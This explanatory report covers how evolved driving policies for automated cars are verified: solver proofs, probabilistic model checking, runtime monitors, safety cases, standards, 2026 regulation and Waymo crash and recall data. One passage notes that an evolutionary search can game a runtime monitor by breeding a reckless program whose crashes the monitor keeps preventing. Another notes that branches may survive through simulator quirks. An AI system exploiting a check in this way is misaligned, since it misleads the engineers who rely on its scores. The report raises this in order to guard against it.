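In *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, Verdier and Mazo (2020) searched for a controller and a quantity of this kind together. The quantity must be zero or negative at every permitted start and positive at the edge of the safe region. It must also keep falling at some minimum rate until the system reaches its goal. If these conditions hold, the system stays in the safe region and eventually reaches the goal. The solver dReal checks the conditions for all states.

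In one test, the controller had to steady a pendulum on a cart, a system with two variables. The researchers fixed the form of the solution, so the search only had to find the constants. This took 12 seconds on average, or three minutes if the controller updated its command only every hundredth of a second. For a three-variable system with such periodic updates, every check exceeded the solver's 20-second limit, so the search ended without a result. When the search also chose the controller's form, for a different three-variable system, it succeeded in seven of ten runs, after about 20 minutes on average. Verdier and Mazo point out that the method may find nothing even if a solution exists.

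Verdier, Kochdumper and colleagues (2020) later evolved a controller for a car in *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems*. They used reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing every state the car could be in at each moment. The car, travelling at about 20 metres per second, had to move left over one second. It could start up to 20 centimetres out of position in each direction and face small disturbances, but it had to finish inside a box 5 centimetres long and 2 centimetres wide.

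Genetic programming produced a candidate controller using seven simulated runs, and reachability analysis then checked it for all permitted starting states. If the check failed, the software added a simulation from the starting state that failed, with a disturbance chosen to make the failure as bad as possible. Ten searches took between 17 minutes and 3.4 hours, with a median of 42 minutes. The reachability calculations took about 3% of that time. An earlier method needed about 10 seconds for the same manoeuvre, but it produced ten controllers for successive time steps, while genetic programming produced a single formula.

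This study comes closest of these to a proven evolved driving policy, but its conditions were far from an emergency. The road was empty, the manoeuvre was fixed in advance, and the model left out tyre grip. A second version limited acceleration and braking to 9.81 metres per second squared and turning to 0.4 radians per second. At 20 metres per second, turning at that limit requires a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the most that the tyres in the example with the child can provide. Braking at the limit during the turn would raise the total to 12.7. A controller could therefore satisfy the proof and still make a real car skid.

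### Why neural networks are harder

In many neural networks, each hidden unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so each unit splits the analysis into two cases. A network with 20 such units can have up to about a million combinations of cases, while a program with five separate "if" statements has at most 32. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that could prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. Later tools handle much larger networks, but often prove only that small changes to one specific input leave the output unchanged.

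Camera images add a more basic problem, because nobody can write a formula like "gap < 2v" that covers every image containing a child. Evolved programs avoid this only because a perception system supplies the gap, and that system is usually a neural network too. Evolved programs also lose their advantage as they grow, since 40 "if" statements allow about a trillion combinations of branches.

A compromise is to verify a program that supervises the networks. In *Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving*, Gangopadhyay, Soora and Dasgupta (2021) trained separate networks for driving straight, turning and changing lanes. A hand-written program chose between them and overrode them if they broke any of five safety rules. A verification tool took 51 seconds to prove the statements that the researchers had added to the program. One was that if the program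 detects a vehicle too close ahead and isn't changing lanes, it brakes fully and sets steering and throttle to zero.

That proves the program reacts as intended, but not that it reacts early enough. The programmers chose the distance that counts as "too close". If they had chosen 2v, then at 20 metres per second the same proof would succeed but the car would still hit the obstacle.

### Checking policies that choose at random

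For a randomised policy, engineers may want to prove that the probability of a crash stays below a limit. Probabilistic model checking does this by listing the possible states, the probability of moving from each to the next, and the resulting equations. PRISM and Storm are well-known tools for it.

Suppose a car is waiting to pull out from behind a parked lorry. Each second, the policy pulls out with a probability of 20% and otherwise keeps waiting. Pulling out carries a 0.2% risk of a crash, and each second of waiting carries a 0.1% risk of a crash from behind. If x is the total probability of a crash, then

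x = 0.2 × 0.002 + 0.8 × (0.001 + 0.999x)

which gives x = 0.60%. If the limit is 0.5%, the policy fails, although no single action carries a risk above 0.2%. If the car pulls out with a probability of 30% each second, x falls to 0.43% and the policy passes. Pulling out at once would be safer still, at 0.2%.

The method can also handle choices whose probabilities are unknown. Suppose a distracted driver behind the car would raise the risk of waiting to 0.3% per second. Even if we don't know how common distracted drivers are, the tool can calculate the worst case. For the policy that pulls out with a probability of 30%, the worst-case risk is 0.89%, so the policy now fails.

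The main obstacle is the number of states. If four road users can each have 20 positions and 10 speeds, there are 1.6 billion combinations, and even then the steps may be coarse enough to miss a collision. The calculation also relies on estimated crash probabilities, and making it exact doesn't correct a bad estimate.

### Monitoring the car as it drives

A runtime monitor checks each action the policy proposes, and a simpler system takes over if the check fails. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the simpler system, rather than the whole policy. Waymo's onboard layer, mentioned earlier, does a similar job for a neural network.

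One well-known set of checks is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017. Its minimum distance behind another car is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B

where v is the speed of the car behind and w that of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or more. B is the hardest braking expected of the car in front. With both cars at 20 metres per second, ρ = 0.5, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8, the distance is 22 metres. If the actual distance is shorter, the car has to brake.

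This guarantee depends on other people's behaviour. If the car in front hits a lorry and stops instantly, the car behind will hit it at about 16 metres per second, even if it did not accelerate before braking. RSS allows for this because it is designed to stop the car from causing accidents, and it cannot prevent every accident that others cause. It also makes the vehicle behind responsible for keeping its distance, so the car can brake hard for a child even if a motorcyclist is following too closely.

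Pek, Althoff and colleagues took a more general approach in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. While the car drives, their software repeats these steps:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The software calculates everywhere that other road users could go without breaking traffic rules.
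3. It looks for a fallback manoeuvre that branches off the proposed trajectory and avoids all those places.
4. If it finds one, the car follows the proposed trajectory as far as the branching point. If not, the car carries out the last fallback that passed the check.

In traffic situations recorded on city streets, the car followed only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users. An evolved policy could replace that planner, and the safety guarantee would not depend on how good the policy was.

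Checks made on the road have to be fast. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) proved that a planned trajectory among six vehicles was safe despite disturbances and measurement errors. The proof took 64 seconds and covered only a few seconds of driving, so this method would be useful before release but not on the road.

Engineers also have to decide how hard the fallback may brake. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 metres per second squared as a compromise between comfort and excessive caution. A car with a quarter-second delay that can see 13 metres of clear road could travel at up to 12.6 metres per second (45 km/h) if its fallback braked at 8 metres per second squared, but only 9.2 metres per second (33 km/h) if it braked at 4.

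A monitor that runs during an evolutionary search can also distort it, because a program that always accelerates may score well if the monitor keeps preventing its crashes. Engineers should count each intervention as a near miss, and also score the policy with the monitor switched off. A monitor that uses the same perception system as the policy gives no protection when that system fails to detect a child.

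### When no action passes the check

In the scene with the child, the car is travelling at 14 metres per second and needs 15.8 metres to stop, but the child is only 13 metres away. Braking and swerving towards the van both fail the check, so the monitor has no safe action to choose. Its designers have to decide in advance what it should do in that case.

The monitor could have prevented this dilemma, since at 12.6 metres per second or less the car would have stopped in time. Whether it would have slowed the car depends on the assumptions built into it. If the assumption is that nobody will step out illegally from between parked cars, 14 metres per second is acceptable, and the car can hit the child without breaking any of the monitor's rules. If the assumption is that somebody could step out anywhere, the car may have to drive very slowly on every street with parked cars. The choice of assumption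 probably affects more lives than the choice between braking and swerving, because it applies on every such street.

Some dilemmas will remain whatever the assumptions. The simplest response to these is to always brake in a straight line. Other road users can predict this and engineers can test it thoroughly, but it means the evolved policy is not used in the situations it was evolved to handle.

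Another option is to rank the rules and break the least important one, which is roughly how the "rulebooks" that Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019 work. A ranking can also arise by accident, so that the order of a list settles an ethical question. The program of Gangopadhyay and colleagues goes through its rules in order and acts on the first one it finds broken. One rule stops the car if the vehicle ahead is too close, and the next prevents it from moving sideways towards a neighbouring vehicle. If a programmer swapped them and vehicles were too close both ahead and alongside, the program would apply the sideways rule and never reach the instruction to stop.

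A third option is to let the evolved policy act within limits. For example, the monitor could permit a swerve only if the car can physically perform it and the swerve's estimated harm is at least three points lower than that of braking. In the original scene, braking scores 12 and swerving 13, so the car brakes. If the van driver makes room and the score for swerving falls to 7, the car may swerve. The margin reduces the chance that a small error in the estimates sends the car into the other lane.

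This design works only if the monitor can recognise a true dilemma. Its calculations deliberately overestimate where other road users could be, so a safe action may fail its check. Handing control to the evolved policy after every failed check would allow risky swerves when ordinary braking was enough. To prove that there is no escape, engineers can separately calculate a region that contains every collision-free position the car could reach. If that region becomes empty, no manoeuvre avoids a collision with the predicted traffic. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) cites a 2015 conference paper on proving that no evasive trajectory exists.

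Such a proof also has to account for uncertainty about what other people will do. In the scene with the child, no action is certain to be safe. Swerving fails the check because the van might not make room, but the car would usually get past. The monitor should therefore distinguish three results: a safe action exists, a collision is certain, or neither can be proved. In the third case, braking is a sensible default, and the evolved policy should be allowed to do something else only if it has shown a clear advantage in tests.

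## Building the safety case and meeting the rules

A safety case sets out why a car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers break one broad claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and record the reasons for doubting that evidence.

### A short case for an emergency policy

Suppose an evolved policy chooses between braking and swerving under the kind of runtime monitor described earlier, which consults it only after failing to find a safe action and permits a swerve only if it has a clear advantage. The top claim might be:

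*Within its operating conditions, the car poses no unreasonable risk, and in emergencies this policy causes less harm than always braking in a straight line.*

The comparison with braking belongs in the claim because there is no reason to install the policy if it can't beat this simpler rule.

The operating conditions could be streets in one city with speed limits of up to 50 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting, where full braking slows the vehicle at a rate of at least 4.5 metres per second squared. They should also include the vehicle model, its tyres and the software version.

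Next come the hazards. The engineering firm HORIBA MIRA (2023) includes both collisions and direct harm to passengers, such as from hard braking, in an example list for automated vehicles. For this policy, the list might be:

- The car swerves when braking would have been enough.
- It brakes when swerving would clearly have done less harm.
- It swerves towards somebody its sensors have missed.
- It skids because the road is more slippery than it estimated.
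- It brakes so hard that it injures a passenger or a motorcyclist hits it from behind.

The table gives the subclaims that deal with these hazards.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The fitness function ranks outcomes correctly | Scores of simple hand-written policies; sources for the injury curves | The curves are weak for children, and the weights are value judgements |
| The tests cover the emergencies the car will meet | Results on unused scenarios, drawn in proportion to how often they occur | The frequencies are estimates, and some kinds of emergency may be missing |
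| The program never commands a manoeuvre the tyres can't deliver | A solver's proof for every permitted input | The proof assumes a correct friction estimate |
| The monitor blocks unjustified swerves | Tests that feed it dangerous commands and late or missing data | It may share a perception system with the policy |
| Real driving matches the assumptions | Logs from cars in which the policy runs but controls nothing | Real emergencies are rare, and nobody reacts to a swerve that didn't happen |

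The subclaims depend on one another. Suppose the policy makes no needless swerve in 3,000 simulated emergencies, which puts its rate of needless swerves below 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the monitor calls the policy once every million kilometres, needless swerves should occur less than once per billion kilometres. If the monitor triggers too easily and calls the policy every 10,000 kilometres, the upper bound rises to one per 10 million kilometres. Most of the extra calls would also be in scenes where braking is enough, and the test may not have included such scenes. Only driving logs can show how often the monitor calls the policy.

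Doubts about individual subclaims also add up. If each of the five subclaims has a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. Reviewers should therefore look for the weakest subclaim.

### What the standards require

None of the main standards deals specifically with evolved driving programs, so engineers have to combine several.

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and whether anyone could prevent that harm. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. A needless swerve into oncoming traffic would probably get level D, because it could kill, the situation is common, and a driverless car has nobody to correct the steering. Engineers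 then have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At level D, the standard also strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Evolved programs full of dead code will fail such tests until somebody removes the dead code.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, such as the two-second program's crash on a wet road. Engineers must look for the conditions that trigger such harm, reduce the risk from the known ones, and argue that few remain undiscovered. Search-based testing is well suited to finding these conditions, but it helps less in arguing that few remain, because a search can't find a hazard that its scenarios can't represent.

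UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases. It lists topics that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for driving. It also requires measurements that show whether the argument still holds after release. For the emergency policy, one would be how often the monitor calls it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the approach to AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to develop them. The AMLAS method, from the University of York, divides the work on a machine-learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the safety argument. Both mainly address models that learn from data, so engineers have to adapt them for evolved policies. The scenarios used in the search take the place of training data, and the fitness function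 needs the same scrutiny as the data.

BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* gives guidance for the whole driving system, including its operation after release. The contents list of an ISO draft on the same subject includes examples of calculating collision rates and of finding evidence for assumptions about injury risk. The injury risk examples are especially relevant here because the choice between braking and swerving may depend on an injury curve.

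### Branches that nobody designed

A reviewer can't ask a programmer what an evolved branch is for, because no programmer wrote it. The branch survived because programs containing it scored well, which may have been due to useful behaviour, a quirk of the simulator or luck.

Engineers can partly reconstruct a purpose for evolved code. Suppose an evolved program has a branch that reduces braking from 8 to 7 metres per second squared when a vehicle is less than 6 metres behind. The search records show that the branch first appeared in a program that did well in scenarios with a close motorcyclist. When the engineers delete the branch, results get worse in 12 of 3,000 scenarios, and all 12 include a motorcyclist. They can now write down a plausible purpose as a requirement: *brake less sharply for a close follower, unless this increases the harm to someone ahead*.

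The branch fails this requirement because, in the scene with the child, braking at 7 instead of 8 metres per second squared raises the impact speed from 6.6 to 7.9 metres per second. The engineers should change the branch or remove it. The branch would have passed if they had based the requirement on what it already does.

If a branch of an evolved policy matches no requirement and improves no scenario, developers should normally remove it and repeat all the tests. Checking hundreds of branches this way may take longer than writing a program by hand, which is a practical reason to keep evolved policies small.

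The search software can contain errors if engineers check every program it produces by other means. The simulator needs much more scrutiny when engineers use its results as evidence.

### Records of the search

To repeat a search, another team needs the random seeds, the code for the search and fitness function, the scenarios, and the exact versions of the simulator and its libraries. The seeds may not be enough if many processors run simulations in parallel, because results that arrive in a different order can change which programs the search selects to breed. The search should therefore also log each selection.

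The team should also keep the rejected candidates. They show how many programs and searches the winner was chosen from, and they can reveal that the winner is fragile, for example if a program that differs from it by one constant crashes often.

The programs that a search produces take up too little storage to justify deleting them. A search with the settings of Shichel and Sipper's racing study produces about 64,000 programs, which would take up about 130 megabytes at 2 kilobytes each. Recordings of every simulated run need far more space, but engineers can usually regenerate them if they keep the old simulator working.

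### What to reassess after a change

Rerunning a search can produce an entirely different program, even if the engineers changed only one scenario. The new program may fix the original fault but introduce others, so the old program's clean record is almost no evidence that the new one is safe.

| Change | What engineers need to repeat | What they may be able to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New search run | Reading, proof, final test and trial drives of the new policy | Hazard list, monitor proof, scenario frequencies |
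| One constant edited by hand | Proof, old tests and a fresh final test | Explanations of unaffected branches |
| New simulator version | All simulated tests, with comparisons against track data | Proofs that don't use the simulator |
| Different tyres or brakes | Friction and delay measurements, proofs and tests | Most of the hazard list |
| New city | Scenario frequencies, traffic rules and the final test | Proofs whose assumptions still hold |

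This is a strong reason to keep the monitor separate from the evolved policy. If the search could alter both, every run would also invalidate the monitor's proof. For an urgent fault, a small manual repair may be safer than another search because engineers can see exactly what has changed.

### The law in December 2026

EU law has the clearest rules on dilemmas, and Britain's draft principles have the clearest rule on predictability. Neither the EU's performance requirements nor the British draft mentions random choice.

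The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. If a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics or prioritize protecting people inside the vehicle over people outside it. This appears to rule out an ethical knob that counts the passenger's life for more than a stranger's, and would also rule out giving a child extra weight for being young. But the car's strategy should take account of road users' vulnerability, so engineers can still use the fact that a pedestrian is easier to injure than a person in a van.

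Choosing an action by a fair draw gives nobody extra weight, but the regulation also requires emergency manoeuvres that minimise risk. A draw is therefore hard to defend unless the actions are about equally harmful. For predictability, cars must signal their intentions and anticipate what others will do, including pedestrians hidden from view.

The regulation also requires the car to record the start of emergency operation, any detected collision and the software version. Timestamps need only be accurate to within one second. In the scene with the child, the car covers the 13 metres in about a second, so investigators would need a much more detailed record to reconstruct the decision.

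Since 2022, the EU has limited approved driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for the removal of this limit, starting with automated valet parking.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved global regulations that require a safety management system, credible tests, recorded data and monitoring after release, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but Regulation No. 185, the version for countries that approve vehicles before sale, is not yet in force. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will take effect in early 2027 if no more than a fifth of them do.

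According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the UN rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes a parallel draft for countries including the United States. Under this draft, the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the system must aim to reduce the severity of any unavoidable collision. Those provisions do not rank potential victims. Developers should check the final text for anything on predictability or random choice.

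Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) proposes ten. One is that vehicles should "behave in a predictable manner" that other road users understand, which would be hard to reconcile with a car that chooses at random between braking and swerving. Another is to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk for any group, which could apply to a policy that repeatedly puts motorcyclists at risk to protect others. The department left out explainability because it thinks other parts of the rules can deal with it better.

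These principles are still in draft. The transport minister, Lightwood (2026), said in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final version would go to Parliament in 2027. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects the Act to be fully implemented in the second half of that year. Permits for driverless passenger services have been legally available since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that nobody was yet using the permit scheme in September.

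In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. As of March 2026, there was no federal equivalent of the EU regulation, according to Sidley. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety, asked for comments on the UN draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but the UN rules do not automatically become US law. In July, NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and their rules differ. California, for example, requires permits, which its Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict. Neither federal nor state law appears to address dilemmas or random choice.

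### What robotaxi crash data show

The largest published record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares these cars with average human drivers in the same five urban areas and adjusts the comparison for where its cars drive most.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected with average drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
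| Any reported injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | −82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | −82% |

The totals in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. Waymo reported similar reductions in an earlier journal study of 56.7 million miles. The Department for Transport also cites an earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

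This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same kinds of street. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crashes reported to NHTSA and published the report numbers, so others can check it. Waymo also raised its estimate of the injury rate for human drivers, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

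Three serious crashes is a small number, however, so allowing for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Individual cities have even less data. Waymo calculates that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than that driver would have a 30% chance of having none.

The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not prove that a car matches the careful and competent driver in the British and UN standards. The figures for human drivers exclude freeways. The data cover only one company, and the Department for Transport warns that other operators' results may differ.

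None of this reveals much about dilemmas, because crash records count injuries but don't show whether the car had to choose which of two people to hit. A good driving system also avoids many dilemmas by slowing down early, which improves its record without testing what it would do in one. Head-on crashes are perhaps the closest category, because a swerve can put the car in the oncoming lane. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against 13 expected, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those figures don't show which vehicle crossed into the other's lane.

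Suppose a scene like the one with the child occurs once every 50 million miles. Waymo's cars would have met about five. Treating total harm as the chance of one severe injury, we would expect 0.65 severe injuries if the cars always braked (12% total harm) and 0.71 if they always swerved (13%). For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 17,000 such scenes under each policy, or roughly 860 billion miles of driving per policy. Evidence about whether to brake or swerve will therefore have to come from simulation, crash research and moral argument.

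### Checking whether a repair worked

A current investigation of Waymo shows why a safety case has to continue after release. Waymo's robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. The company issued a software recall in December 2025 and said it had fully deployed the repair by 17 November. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the repair had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the repair date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

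Later incidents show that the repair did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced how often the cars failed. The fleet may have met many more school buses in the year after the repair than in the year before. If there were 40 incidents before and 60 after, but four times as many encounters, the failure rate per encounter would have fallen by about 62%. NHTSA therefore needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met, as well as how many they passed illegally.

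Earlier in 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some had entered freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). In November it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, after California had barred its cars from the state's freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871.

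A team with an evolved policy should decide before release how it would judge a repair. It could record every emergency in which the monitor calls the policy, set a rate of needless swerves at which it will switch the policy off, and keep straight-line braking ready as a replacement. It should also decide which collisions count against the policy. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes a proposal to stop listing every collision as an example of a system failing to meet the UN rules, because some are unavoidable. Someone outside the development team should judge whether a collision was unavoidable, because the developers could otherwise dismiss each failure as a dilemma that no policy could have solved.
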